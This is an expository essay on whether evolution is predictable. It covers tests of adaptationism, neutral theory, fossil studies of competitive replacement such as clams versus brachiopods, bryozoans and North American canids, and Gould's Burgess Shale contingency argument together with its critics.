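The test starts with what Orzack and Sober called a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and most constraints. Selection is sufficient if adding these causes would not significantly improve the predictions. The predicted values have to match the observed ones within the expected sampling error, because predicting only the direction correctly shows just that selection is important.

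A model must match the behavior of individuals as well as the population average. Suppose it predicts that each animal should dig its own nest 60% of the time and enter another animal's nest the rest of the time. The average would also be 60% if six animals in ten always dug and the others never did, but no animal would follow the predicted strategy. Something other than selection might then explain the differences between the animals.

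Orzack and Sober examined hundreds of studies and found only two sets that met both requirements, though they acknowledged they might have missed a few. The first set concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dug nests or entered those of other females. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviors did not differ significantly from the predicted mix, and individual females did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers could not make the same model fit a population in Michigan. The second set tested sex ratios in 12 strains of *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another, so selection was important but not sufficient to explain the results.

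Two sets of studies were too few to settle a claim about most traits. Orzack and Sober thought 40 or 50 might be enough, and that biologists could perhaps complete them within about ten years. If 45 of 50 traits proved locally optimal, they would accept adaptationism. Around 2010, however, there were still very few suitable studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, objected that Orzack and Sober's test favoured selection. Godfrey-Smith explains that a selection-only model passes the test if it predicts well, even if a drift-only model would predict just as well. Orzack and Sober had said that more evidence was needed when models tied in this way, but their main statement of the test did not allow for ties. Brandon and Rausher also thought that optimality models were unsuitable for measuring how important selection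 is, because they regarded local optimality as a separate claim.

Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing models of similar complexity, some based on selection and others on drift or the rules of growth. This removes the built-in advantage for selection and avoids favoring a model that fits better merely because it has more adjustable parameters. He did not require each individual to match the optimum, which suits a forecaster who only needs to predict the population as a whole.

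Biologists may have had little reason to carry out either test. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that they seldom use optimality models to claim that selection is the only important influence on a trait. Even those interested in the wider question can find their results hard to interpret. Herre, Machado and West studied fig wasps whose sex ratios fitted the predicted trend but seldom the predicted values, according to *Adaptationism and Optimality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They argued that nobody could interpret such a result without also testing the model's assumptions.

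### Neutral theory and the complexity of genomes

Orzack and Sober had good reason to leave molecules out of their definition. In his neutral theory, proposed in 1968, the geneticist Motoo Kimura attributed most variation in DNA and proteins to mutation and drift rather than selection.

The theory makes a prediction about the rate of change. Suppose mutations with no effect on fitness arise at a rate u per gene copy in each generation. A population of N individuals has 2N copies of the gene, so 2Nu such mutations appear every generation. Without selection, every copy has the same chance, 1/2N, of being the one from which all later copies descend. The rate at which new mutations replace old versions throughout the population is therefore

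2Nu × 1/2N = u

Population size cancels out, so the rate depends only on how often neutral mutations arise. If that rate is steady, the number of differences between two species can serve as a clock for dating their common ancestor. A biologist can thus predict roughly how many neutral changes will accumulate without knowing anything about the environment, but cannot predict which ones. In Kimura's theory, selection still removes harmful mutations. Changes that leave a protein's sequence intact should therefore accumulate faster than those that alter it, and comparing the two rates helps biologists detect selection.

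Drift can also determine the fate of slightly harmful mutations. Orzack and Sober treat a variant as effectively neutral when 2Ns is far below one. If an extra piece of DNA lowers fitness by one part in 100,000, 2Ns is 200 in a population of ten million, and selection will almost certainly remove it. In a population of 10,000, 2Ns is only 0.2, and the piece may spread by drift.

In 2007 the geneticist Michael Lynch used this difference to explain why animals and plants have more complicated genomes than bacteria. Animal and plant genes contain introns, stretches that the cell must cut out of a gene's working copy before it can make a protein, and their genomes carry many mobile elements that insert copies of themselves. Lynch argued that such additions are often slightly harmful at first, partly because they give damaging mutations more places to strike. Selection can remove them in the enormous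 populations of bacteria, but they accumulate in the smaller populations of animals and plants. Some later acquired useful functions. A model with selection alone would get even the direction of change wrong, because it would predict that genomes stay compact.

Biologists still disagree about how far this reasoning extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some think completely neutral evolution is rare, and that others regard triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, as a perfect catalyst. Dawkins accepts that much evolutionary change may be non-adaptive but places it in the "boring parts of evolution". Kimura rejected that attitude, arguing that science should explain what is true whether or not it concerns adaptation. In the more recent *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick judges that neutral explanations have their strongest support for molecular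 traits, and that selection is more likely to be enough to explain the form and function of bodies.

### Recent doubts about the question

Some philosophers now doubt that anyone can test empirical adaptationism. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, imagines a population with three variants of a trait. Drift eliminates the fittest variant while it is still rare, and selection then spreads the second fittest through the whole population. Both causes are necessary for this outcome, and there is no obvious way to calculate which contributed more. Zhang argues that such cases are common, since drift eliminates most new beneficial mutations.

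The narrower claim that selection is usually the only important cause can be tested without this comparison, but only with a representative sample of traits. Zhang points out that nobody has clearly defined the full set of traits to sample from. Optimality models also cover different stretches of evolutionary time, so their results are hard to combine.

Novick thinks that Orzack and Sober's test can produce empirical results, but that these answer only some of the questions about a trait. A successful selection-only model explains why the trait spread instead of the other variants present, but not why still other variants never appeared or how a population crossed a valley in the fitness landscape to reach its present peak. Novick argues that a biologist who treats the model as a complete explanation must already have decided that adaptation is the question that matters most. On this view,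 the empirical and methodological versions of adaptationism both depend on the explanatory one.

A forecaster does not need an overall ranking of evolutionary causes. In Zhang's example, a forecast based on selection alone would have wrongly predicted the fittest variant, regardless of how much of the outcome is attributed to selection or drift. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, likewise argued that biologists must determine whether adaptationism is true trait by trait.

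Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2009), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, propose that adaptationism may be appropriate at a fine scale but not at a coarse one. At the fine scale, most populations may be on or near a local fitness peak, and selection can explain why they stay there. At the coarse scale, which covers all conceivable organisms, most forms have never existed, and constraints often explain why. Optimality models have succeeded at the fine scale, so their success gives little support to forecasts about which major groups will flourish or what new kinds of organism will evolve.

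## Fossil tests since 1980 of whether better competitors replace worse ones

Evidence on why some major groups of organisms flourish while others decline must come mostly from fossils. One group has often taken over the ecological role of another. Clams now far outnumber brachiopods, which also have two shells and filter food from seawater, and mammals fill many of the roles that dinosaurs once had. Biologists long explained such changes by saying that a better-adapted group gradually outcompeted its rival. If they were right, we could predict which of two groups would prevail by comparing their designs.

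The usual evidence that one group had outcompeted another was a graph showing its number of genera or families rising through time while the other group's fell. Palaeontologists call this pattern a double wedge. In the nineteenth century the naturalist Louis Agassiz used it to argue that clams were generally superior to brachiopods, and textbooks were still repeating the example in 1980.

### What would count as evidence

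A double wedge can appear without competition, because two groups may respond differently to the same environmental change, and they may not even need the same resources. Armoured jawless fishes declined during the Devonian as jawed vertebrates diversified, and the two groups overlapped in time, place and body size. But according to *Discriminating signal from noise in the fossil record of early vertebrates*, the jawless fishes apparently fed on sediment or tiny particles, while the jawed vertebrates had much more varied diets and many were predators.

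Packham (2015), in *The role of species competition in biodiversity*, describes two ways in which one group can take over from another. In active displacement, the newcomers diversify while the established group is still thriving, and their success causes its decline. In passive replacement, the established group holds the newcomers back until something else causes it to decline. Dates can help to distinguish the two by showing whether the newcomers diversified before or after the established group declined. Rates can also help, because under active displacement the established group should lose species faster, or produce new ones more slowly, as the number of competing species grows.

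Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, set four conditions for proving that competition caused an extinction. Researchers must be able to measure the traits on which survival depended, identify competitors that used the same resources in the same places, follow the losing group from beginning to end, and rule out other causes. They doubt that any fossil group meets all four conditions.

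They therefore studied steam locomotives, whose displacement by electric and diesel engines and motor vehicles is well documented. The average pulling force of new steam designs showed no clear trend until 1881, when the first electric tramway in a major city opened, and then rose steadily. Strotz and Lieberman suggest that one group may replace another only if the two need almost exactly the same resources and the established group cannot switch to a different way of life. Locomotives do not reproduce, so the comparison suggests what to look for in fossils but does not show how often such replacement happens.

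### Brachiopods and clams

The textbook example of competitive replacement, clams driving out brachiopods, failed an early test. In *Clams and brachiopods*, Gould and Calloway (1980) counted genera separately for the periods before and after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. If clams had been driving out brachiopods, the number of brachiopod genera should have tended to fall as the number of clam genera rose. Within each period, however, the two counts tended to rise and fall together. Clams increased over time while brachiopods held steady, and clams appeared to replace brachiopods because the extinction devastated brachiopods and did relatively little harm to clams. Gould and Calloway warned that some of the correlation might reflect the amount of surviving rock, since more rock yields more fossils of both groups.

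Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, estimated the rates at which genera appeared and disappeared, using a method that allows for gaps in the fossil record. At the end of the Permian, brachiopods went extinct at almost twice the rate of bivalves, the group that includes clams, and several major groups of brachiopods vanished. Those that survived or arose later showed no long-term decline over the next two periods, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian.

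These results also count against simple passive replacement. Bivalves were already diversifying before the extinction, and their abundance afterwards did not stop brachiopods from recovering. Guo and colleagues conclude that the extinction and the hot oceans that followed largely explain the switch. Bivalves had the advantage of surviving the extinction better, but a biologist comparing how well the two groups fed or competed for space in the Permian would not have measured this.

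The groups may still have affected each other. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades ‘compete’*, cite a 2015 analysis by Liow, Reitan and Harnik, which found signs that losses in one group raised the rate at which new genera appeared in the other. Such an influence would be much weaker than one group driving out the other.

### Bryozoans: winning contests without eliminating the rival

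Bryozoans provide unusually direct evidence of competition. These tiny animals live in colonies, many of which encrust shells and stones. When two colonies meet, one may grow over the other, and a fossil can preserve the result. McKinney (1995), in *One hundred million years of competitive interactions between bryozoan clades*, compiled such encounters between cheilostomes and the older cyclostomes. Cheilostomes won about 66% of them throughout the past 100 million years. They also became much more diverse than cyclostomes.

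Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000), in *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, asked whether competition between species could produce this history. They used a coupled logistic model, in which each group's growth slows as the other takes up room. In a simple version, the number of genera in the first group, D₁, changes at the rate

r₁D₁[1 − (D₁ + D₂)/K₁]

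where D₂ is the number of genera in the second group, r₁ is the first group's growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K₁ is the total diversity at which it stops growing. The second group follows the same rule with its own values. Suppose K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 200, and the groups have 150 genera between them. The bracket is then −0.5 for the first group and +0.25 for the second, so the first shrinks while the second grows. If r₁ is 0.02 per million years, the first group loses 1% of its genera per million years, and at that pace it would take about 70 million years to halve.

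Sepkoski and colleagues found that their model matched the bryozoans' history, provided they added a mass extinction like the one at the end of the Cretaceous. Cyclostome genera seldom went extinct, so the model predicted only a slow decline even against superior competitors. The match shows that competition could have caused the pattern, but other causes might also have produced it.

Lidgard and colleagues tested the case again with 40,190 fossil occurrences. They estimate that cheilostomes became the majority of species in local fossil assemblages about 85 to 75 million years ago, and had more genera worldwide by about 77 to 69 million years ago. Both dates precede the end-Cretaceous extinction, so the extinction did not cause the initial switch.

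The team then tested whether changes in one group's rates helped predict later changes in the other's. If cheilostomes were actively displacing cyclostomes, a burst of new cheilostome genera should have been followed by fewer new cyclostome genera or more cyclostome extinctions. The data favoured no relationship in either case. They moderately supported a link between the two groups' extinction rates, with each influencing the other. Changes in the local share of species did not predict the global rates.

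The team had too few overgrowth results to include them in this analysis, so it does not rule out competition. It shows that success in individual contests may only weakly determine the fate of a whole group. Cyclostomes lost about two-thirds of their encounters for 100 million years and are still alive. Lidgard and colleagues suggest that some ways of reproducing and settling may have helped cyclostomes avoid encounters.

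### North American dogs

The dog family provides a stronger case for the extinction of entire groups. It appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies. Only the Caninae, which include wolves, foxes and domestic dogs, survive. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues investigated why the other two, the Hesperocyoninae and the Borophaginae, died out.

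The team used about 1,500 fossil occurrences of 120 species in the dog family. *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages* (Alisson, 2015) reports another 744 occurrences of 115 species from five other families of carnivores, including cats and bears. From these records the researchers estimated when each species arose and disappeared, then tested whether rates of speciation and extinction changed with the number of competing species, body size or climate. Competition had the largest effect. As rival groups diversified, the two extinct subfamilies lost more species and produced fewer new ones.

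The Borophaginae started out smaller than the Hesperocyoninae, but they grew larger over time and probably came to hunt similar prey. Extinctions among the Hesperocyoninae rose between 20 and 10 million years ago. The Borophaginae reached some 30 to 40 species, declined after cats arrived from Eurasia, and disappeared about four million years ago. Cats apparently had no such effect on the Caninae, perhaps because the two groups lived differently.

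The main weakness is that the number of species in a rival group is only an indirect measure of competition, since the species may have lived far apart or eaten different things. The date of cats' arrival is also uncertain. Alisson puts it at about 20 million years ago, whereas *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* puts it at about 10 million, which would be too late to explain the earlier extinctions among the Hesperocyoninae.

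In *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025) measured competition more directly, by combining data on where species lived, their body size, and the shape of their skulls and teeth. They found that competition slowed the formation of new species early in the dog family's history but was not linked to extinction. This weakens the case that one subfamily drove out another, but it leaves the effect of cats untested because their published dataset (2026) covers only the dog family.

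### The advantage of incumbents

An established group can hold out against a rival that might eventually do better, because its populations are large and already adapted to the available food and habitat. A newcomer starts out rare and may at first be poorly adapted to its new way of life. The descendants of a small insect-eating mammal might make excellent large plant-eaters, but the first of them to try leaves would have to compete with specialised leaf-eaters. On a fitness landscape, the incumbents occupy the slopes that newcomers would have to climb to reach the higher peak.

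A mass extinction can remove this advantage. According to Roy (1996), a common view is that such events make replacements possible by reducing established groups and giving others a chance to diversify. Gould used mass extinctions to argue that life's history would not repeat itself. The standard example is the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, mostly as small animals, and evolved into large plant-eaters and predators only after those dinosaurs were gone.

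Researchers still dispute when placental mammals, which include most living mammal species, began to diversify. *Near-Stasis in the Long-Term Diversification of Mesozoic Tetrapods* reports that fossils suggest placentals were absent or very rare before the impact, but most estimates from DNA imply that many of their branches had already separated by then. Both findings could be compatible with incumbency, since lineages can separate long before their members become large or take up new diets.

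Dinosaurs took some 30 million years to dominate life on land after they first definitely appear in the fossil record, according to *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy*. Researchers still disagree about whether dinosaurs outcompeted their rivals or expanded after those rivals had declined.

### How much depended on where the asteroid struck

If mammals needed the dinosaurs to disappear, their later success depended on the effects of a single asteroid impact. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, estimated the probability that an asteroid of the same size, about nine kilometres across, would have caused a mass extinction if it had struck a random place on Earth. They used the hypothesis of Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, that the impact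 burned organic matter in the rocks and that soot high in the atmosphere blocked sunlight and cooled the planet.

The calculation for the actual impact site in Mexico starts with about 130 billion tonnes of organic carbon in the burned rock. If 6.5% became soot and 4.2% of that soot stayed aloft and spread around the world, roughly 350 million tonnes entered the atmosphere. In a climate model, that much soot cooled the globe by 8 to 10 °C. Kaiho and Oshima then mapped the organic matter in rocks at the end of the Cretaceous and repeated the calculation for other sites.

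| Organic matter in the rocks | Share of Earth's surface | Calculated global cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7% | 0–4 °C |
| Medium | 19.7% | 4–8 °C |
| High | 10.4% | 8–11 °C |
| Very high | 2.1% | 11 °C or more |

Kaiho and Oshima assumed that a mass extinction required cooling of about 8 to 10 °C, so only the last two rows count, about 13% of the surface. The share would be about 32% if 4 °C had been enough, and about 2% if 11 °C had been necessary. They also chose the 4.2% figure to reproduce the amount of soot that their earlier work had linked to the extinction, so the calculation is not independent evidence that soot was the cause.

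Senel and colleagues (2023) give a larger role to fine rock dust. In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, they calculated that it could have stayed in the atmosphere for up to 15 years, whereas Kaiho and Oshima had dismissed it as too short-lived. If dust did much of the damage, organic-rich rock mattered less and an impact elsewhere could also have been disastrous. The 13% figure therefore depends on one hypothesis about the cause, and it applies only given that the asteroid hit Earth.

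Recent evidence from North America suggests that dinosaurs were not already dying out before the impact. If they had been, the impact would matter less to the long-run outcome. Dean and colleagues (2025), in *The structure of the end-Cretaceous dinosaur fossil record in North America*, analysed about 8,000 fossils and estimated separately the area that dinosaurs occupied and the chance of finding their remains. The occupied area stayed roughly stable for the four groups they studied, while the chance of finding fossils fell. Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Late-surviving New Mexican dinosaurs illuminate high end-Cretaceous diversity and provinciality*, dated a varied dinosaur community to within about 400,000 years of the impact. Dinosaurs on other continents may have fared differently, but even a worldwide decline would not show that mammals were causing it.

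### How often superiority predicts replacement

Single cases cannot show how common competitive replacement is, because researchers tend to choose cases where competition already looks likely. In *Replacement events among tetrapods*, Benton and Storrs surveyed the families of four-limbed animals and their descendants from the Devonian to the present. They sorted the families by habitat, diet, body size and region, then checked whether each new family overlapped in time with a potential competitor in the same category or appeared soon after one. Only about 5% of cases met this minimum requirement for a competitive explanation. Most new families seem to have moved into ways of life that no similar family was using.

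Some of that 5% may have had other causes, since overlap does not prove competition. But the categories were also broad enough to miss some real competition. University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families* explains that Benton assigned each family to the categories that best suited its species as a whole, so the method could miss competition between unusual members of two families. It also could not detect competition between species of the same family.

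The figure also doesn't mean that a superior competitor has a 5% chance of replacing an inferior one. To calculate that chance, biologists would need a list of groups judged superior before the outcome was known, including those that never replaced another group. No such list exists, and researchers have often inferred a group's superiority from its eventual success. Bryozoans come closest to providing an independent measurement, and the better competitors among them became more diverse over tens of millions of years without eliminating their rivals. In the dog family, where the case for elimination is stronger, the Borophaginae survived for roughly 6 to 16 million years after cats arrived, depending on when that was. Anyone using competitive superiority to make a forecast over such long periods also has to assume that no catastrophe will intervene and that the weaker group will not find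 another way to live.

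## Gould's 1989 argument that life's history would not repeat

If superior competitors seldom drove out their rivals, a rerun of life's history might well produce different winners. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) argued that it would, and the book made replaying life's tape a standard thought experiment in biology. He combined an interpretation of some very early animal fossils with a general claim about why some groups survive and others do not. Later research has overturned much of his interpretation of the fossils, but the general claim depends on them less than he suggested and should be assessed separately.

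### The fossils of the Burgess Shale

The Burgess Shale is a fossil deposit in the Canadian Rockies that is a little over 500 million years old. It dates from shortly after the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals first appear in the fossil record. Mudslides carried the animals into a stagnant basin, where even soft bodies left fossils. Only 14% of the animal specimens have shells or other hard skeletons. Gould noted that without the soft-bodied species, the site would have yielded an unremarkable collection of about 33 genera instead of about 120.

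Charles Walcott, who found the deposit in 1909, placed nearly all of its animals in familiar groups. From the late 1960s the Cambridge palaeontologist Harry Whittington re-examined them, later with two students, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris, and they found that many did not belong in those groups. Walcott had called *Opabinia* a crustacean, but it had five eyes, a long nozzle at the front and no legs that Whittington could find. Walcott had also described other fossils as a jellyfish, a sea cucumber and the limb of an arthropod, the group that includes insects and crabs. Whittington and Briggs showed in 1985 that these were the mouth, body and feeding limb of one kind of animal, the large predator *Anomalocaris*.

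By Gould's count, the team had described eight animals that belonged to no known phylum, the broad level of classification that separates arthropods from molluscs. He expected the total to reach 15 or 20. He also counted at least 20 arthropod designs outside the four major groups that contain all other arthropods.

Gould distinguished diversity, the number of species, from disparity, the range of different body designs. Three species of mice are as diverse as an elephant, an ant and a tree, but much less disparate. He thought the number of animal species had risen since the Cambrian while disparity had fallen, because most early designs died out and later species were variations on the few that remained.

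### The argument

Gould's reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. Animals reached their greatest disparity soon after the Cambrian explosion.
2. Most of the early designs then disappeared.
3. Nobody at the time could have picked the survivors by their merits.
4. The surviving designs limited what their descendants could become.

He concluded that a rerun would probably leave different survivors, and therefore a very different living world.

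Gould imagined ten designs surviving out of a hundred to show how many outcomes were possible. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. For the arthropods, with about 24 designs and four survivors, the number is 10,626, so a fair lottery would pick the same four about once in 10,000 reruns. But these numbers measure repeatability only if every design has the same chance. If each of the four designs that survived had started with a 90% chance, all four would survive in about two-thirds of reruns. Gould allowed that some groups may have had an advantage.

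Gould's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise. Whittington, Briggs and Conway Morris at first assumed that the survivors were better adapted, but they came to doubt that an observer in the Cambrian could have identified them. The most common arthropod in Walcott's quarry was *Marrella*, which belonged to none of the four major arthropod groups. *Aysheaia*, a possible relative of the insects, was a slow animal that lived around sponges. The Royal Ontario Museum's *A Burgess Shale Primer* confirms that *Marrella* was abundant and recurrent, while *Aysheaia* was scarce and restricted to a few fossil beds.

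Abundance at one site is a poor measure of merit, though, and an advantage in physiology or reproduction might leave no trace in a fossil. Gould admitted that nobody knew whether survival had been a lottery. The Burgess Shale records a brief period, so it has almost no evidence of when or how the losing designs disappeared. He suggested instead studying echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins, whose hard skeletons left a longer record. They had 20 to 30 basic designs early in their history and have five today. If the lost designs vanished during mass extinctions while still abundant, luck probably played a large part, but if they dwindled separately at different times, competition would be a better explanation.

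The fourth premise is easier to defend. Most fishes have fins made of thin parallel rays, which could not support an animal's weight on land. Land vertebrates descend from a small group of fishes whose fins had a strong central axis, which apparently evolved for some use in the water. Gould thought that if this group had died out, insects and plants might have had the land to themselves.

### Identical and altered reruns

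Gould describes the rerun in two ways. In the book's preface, he rewinds the tape to the Burgess Shale and plays it again "from an identical starting point". Elsewhere he changes a small early event. His favourite illustration of this is the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows the hero what his town would have become if he had never been born.

Evolution would be unpredictable in Beatty's sense if identical reruns ended differently, but it could still be completely deterministic if only the altered reruns did, just as the answer to a calculation can depend heavily on one digit of the input. Testing the effect of an alteration also requires identical reruns as a control. If someone removes a single worm from the Cambrian sea and the rerun produces no vertebrates, the worm matters only if vertebrates appear more often in reruns that keep it.

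Gould's evidence bears mostly on the altered version. A Cambrian observer would have known too little to pick the winners, but the same animals might still have won every time. His account of mass extinctions also leaves open whether the outcome would repeat. Gould doubted that survival in them was truly random, and suspected that most survivors came through because of features that had evolved for other purposes. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, can form resting spores when nutrients run short each year, and these may have helped them survive the darkness after the end-Cretaceous asteroid impact. Nobody could have predicted this from how well diatoms competed in normal times, but the spores would presumably save them again if the same asteroid struck.

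To show that evolution would diverge if rerun from the same starting point, biologists need repeated runs, which fossils cannot provide. Gould thought such an experiment was impossible. Blount and colleagues point out that biologists have since done small versions of it, some starting from identical populations and others from populations with different histories.

### Were the animals so strange?

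*Hallucigenia*, whose name best captured the strangeness of the Burgess Shale animals, was the first of them to lose much of that strangeness. In 1977 Conway Morris reconstructed it walking on stiff paired spines, with a row of soft tentacles along its back. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang compared it with related fossils from Chengjiang in China and concluded that this reconstruction was upside down. The tentacles were legs, and the spines pointed upwards, probably for defence. Martin Smith and Jean-Bernard Caron reported in 2015 that earlier reconstructions had also put the head at the wrong end. *Hallucigenia* now looks like an early relative of the velvet worms, soft-bodied animals with stubby legs that live in damp forests, and the layered structure of its claws supports this.

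Palaeontologists have since proposed known relatives for all eight of the animals that Gould counted as separate phyla:

| Animal | Probable living relatives |
|---|---|
| *Opabinia* | Arthropods |
| *Anomalocaris* | Arthropods |
| *Hallucigenia* | Velvet worms |
| *Wiwaxia* | Molluscs, though some researchers favoured segmented worms |
| *Odontogriphus* | Molluscs |
| *Amiskwia* | Arrow worms and some tiny jawed animals |
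| *Nectocaris* | Squid and their relatives in a 2010 study, arrow worms in a 2025 one |
| *Dinomischus* | Comb jellies |

Some of these placements are still disputed, but the general explanation is widely accepted. A lineage that split off before the last common ancestor of all living arthropods would have had some arthropod features and lacked others. *Anomalocaris*, for example, had jointed feeding limbs but no jointed walking legs. Later researchers interpreted such mixtures as stages in the evolution of arthropods, rather than as signs of a new phylum, as Whittington and Briggs had.

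Related animals can have very different bodies, as bats and whales do, though both are mammals. Identifying an animal's relatives therefore does not establish how different its body was. Gould's first premise concerned the degree of anatomical difference between animals, but in 1989 he had no measurement of it. Briggs and Fortey later acknowledged that his book provoked attempts to measure it.

In 1992, Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills published a direct test in *Science* of Gould's statement that the Burgess Shale contained a range of anatomical designs "never again equaled". They scored Cambrian and living arthropods on the same list of anatomical characters and compared how much the animals in each set differed from one another. The Cambrian animals differed about as much as the living ones. This contradicted Gould's statement, at least for arthropods, the group he had relied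 on most.

The result depends on which characters the researchers choose. Gould discussed this problem in a footnote in 1989. Biologists separate the main groups of arthropods largely by how their body segments are grouped and what limbs they carry. These features vary little within each living group but varied a great deal in the Cambrian, so a count based on them will make Cambrian arthropods look exceptionally varied. Living crustaceans alone vary more in size and way of life than all the Burgess arthropods together. Gould thought this was a poor objection because biologists classify animals by basic anatomy, not habits. But a Cambrian biologist would have had no reason to treat the arrangement of segments as more basic than other parts of anatomy.

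Gould replied to his critics in 1991 that a family tree records the order in which lineages branched, not how different their bodies became, so fitting the Burgess animals into a tree could not refute him. After the 1992 measurements, he and the palaeontologist Michael Foote argued that equal disparity would still be remarkable because arthropods had reached it so early. This is a fair point about the speed of early evolution, but it is weaker than the claim in *Wonderful Life* that disparity rose quickly and then fell.

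Gould also had evidence for an early peak from the histories of 708 families of marine invertebrates, which he had plotted with two colleagues. Families that arose in the Cambrian or the following period tended to have most of their genera in the first half of their existence, while later families showed no such tendency. But the plots counted genera, so they measure diversity and cannot show that early animals had a wider range of body designs.

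### What survives of the argument

With less early disparity, a rerun would start with fewer radically different bodies, and Gould's picture of seas full of animals unlike any living phylum loses much of its support. His conclusion does not depend on that picture, however, because two similar lineages are enough for contingency if either could have survived and their descendants would have differed greatly. *Opabinia* may be related to arthropods, but that does not make its extinction more predictable.

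High disparity would not have established Gould's conclusion either. He granted that someone could accept everything he wrote about the lost designs and still hold that they were inferior and bound to lose. Whether disparity was high or low, his argument depends on the premise that the lost designs were not inferior, and neither the reclassified animals nor the 1992 measurements tested that premise.

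Later fossils also weakened one of Gould's examples. He ended the book with *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal that Conway Morris had identified as a chordate, the phylum that includes vertebrates. Gould suggested that if *Pikaia* had not survived, there would have been no vertebrates and no people. In 1999 Chinese researchers described fish-like vertebrates from Chengjiang, a fossil site roughly ten million years older than the Burgess Shale. The vertebrate lineage was therefore already separate by the time of the Burgess Shale, and its future did not depend on *Pikaia*. It may still have depended on the survival of some other small, inconspicuous animal.

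Gould also limited his claim from the start. He thought the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable, given the chemistry of the early oceans, and that geometry forces large animals to have different shapes from small ones. He also expected mobile animals to have matching left and right sides. In his view, such laws set broad limits, and contingency decides nearly everything people want to know about what happened within them. So how much evolution repeats itself depends partly on which questions someone finds interesting.

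### Conway Morris changes sides

In 1985 Conway Morris wrote that if the early diversification of animals ran again, relatives of *Wiwaxia* might succeed in place of molluscs. Gould quoted the passage with approval and presented him as one of the heroes of his story. But in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), Conway Morris rejected the conclusions Gould had drawn from their shared material.

New fossils were part of the reason. Conway Morris had helped describe complete specimens from Greenland of *Halkieria*, a slug-like animal covered in small plates with a larger shell at each end. The plates resembled those of *Wiwaxia*, and he argued that such animals linked phyla that had seemed unconnected. Researchers have since revised several of those links, but they still look for intermediate forms.

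Conway Morris's other reason was convergence. He and Gould debated it in the magazine *Natural History* at the end of 1998, under the title "Showdown on the Burgess Shale". Conway Morris conceded that a rerun might not produce whales, but he thought it would very probably produce some fast ocean-going animal that strained its food from seawater, because many lineages can reach the same way of life. Gould replied, among other things, that Conway Morris had not told readers how firmly he had once held the view he was now attacking.

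The complaint was reasonable, but a scientist may change sides for good reasons, and Conway Morris had new specimens. On whales, the two were partly answering different questions. Gould asked whether particular lineages and body designs would return, and Conway Morris asked whether their ecological roles would be filled. The Burgess Shale shows that the answers can differ greatly, since someone who knew only modern seas could have guessed its animals' roles but not their bodies. In a 1986 study, Conway Morris had found that these animals, however odd their anatomy, fed in ordinary ways. About 60% of individuals picked food from the sediment, 30% filtered it from the water, and 10% were predators or scavengers.

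In *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of Conway Morris's book, Foote asked which features of life's history were practically inevitable, which were highly contingent, and how anyone could tell. Answering this requires knowing how often each feature would evolve if life's history were repeated, which we cannot learn from a single history. Conway Morris used independent lineages as a substitute for reruns, so his argument depends on whether those lineages are independent enough.

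### Beatty's thesis and Sober's reply

If evolution could have gone differently, so could many of the regularities that biologists use to make predictions. Beatty argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995) that every generalisation about living things is one of two kinds. Some follow from mathematics, physics or chemistry. For example, on any planet, an animal that doubles in length without changing shape would have four times the surface area and eight times the volume. All other generalisations are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that might not have occurred. Beatty concluded that biology has no laws of its own.

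Mendel's rule of inheritance is a good example. An individual with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its offspring. The rule holds because of how cells divide to make eggs and sperm, a process that itself evolved. Some genes break the rule. Male house mice that carry one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype can pass it to more than 90% of their young. If such genes became common, the rule would fail more often. Beatty's argument is strongest where the same ancestors under the same selection could have evolved different rules, as in Gould's identical reruns.

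Sober replied in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology* (1997). A regularity that evolved because of certain conditions is contingent, since those conditions might not have occurred. But the statement "if these conditions hold, the regularity will evolve" may be true whether or not the conditions ever occur, so it is not contingent in the same way. If chance affects the outcome, the statement becomes "if these conditions hold, the regularity will evolve with probability p", which can also be a law. Sober added that many models in evolutionary biology already have this conditional form. Fisher's conclusion about the sex ratio, for example, follows from his assumptions by mathematics alone.

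Beatty had already placed mathematical truths outside distinctively biological generalisations, so he and Sober disagree partly over what to call a law of biology. Sober's answer shows that contingency leaves room for conditional prediction, but it does not supply the conditions. Hamilton's formula for wasps depends on only a few, such as how many mothers share a host, and researchers can check each one. Nobody could list the corresponding conditions for the origin of vertebrates, or estimate p from the one time it happened.

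## The case for predictable evolution from convergence, 1998 to 2026

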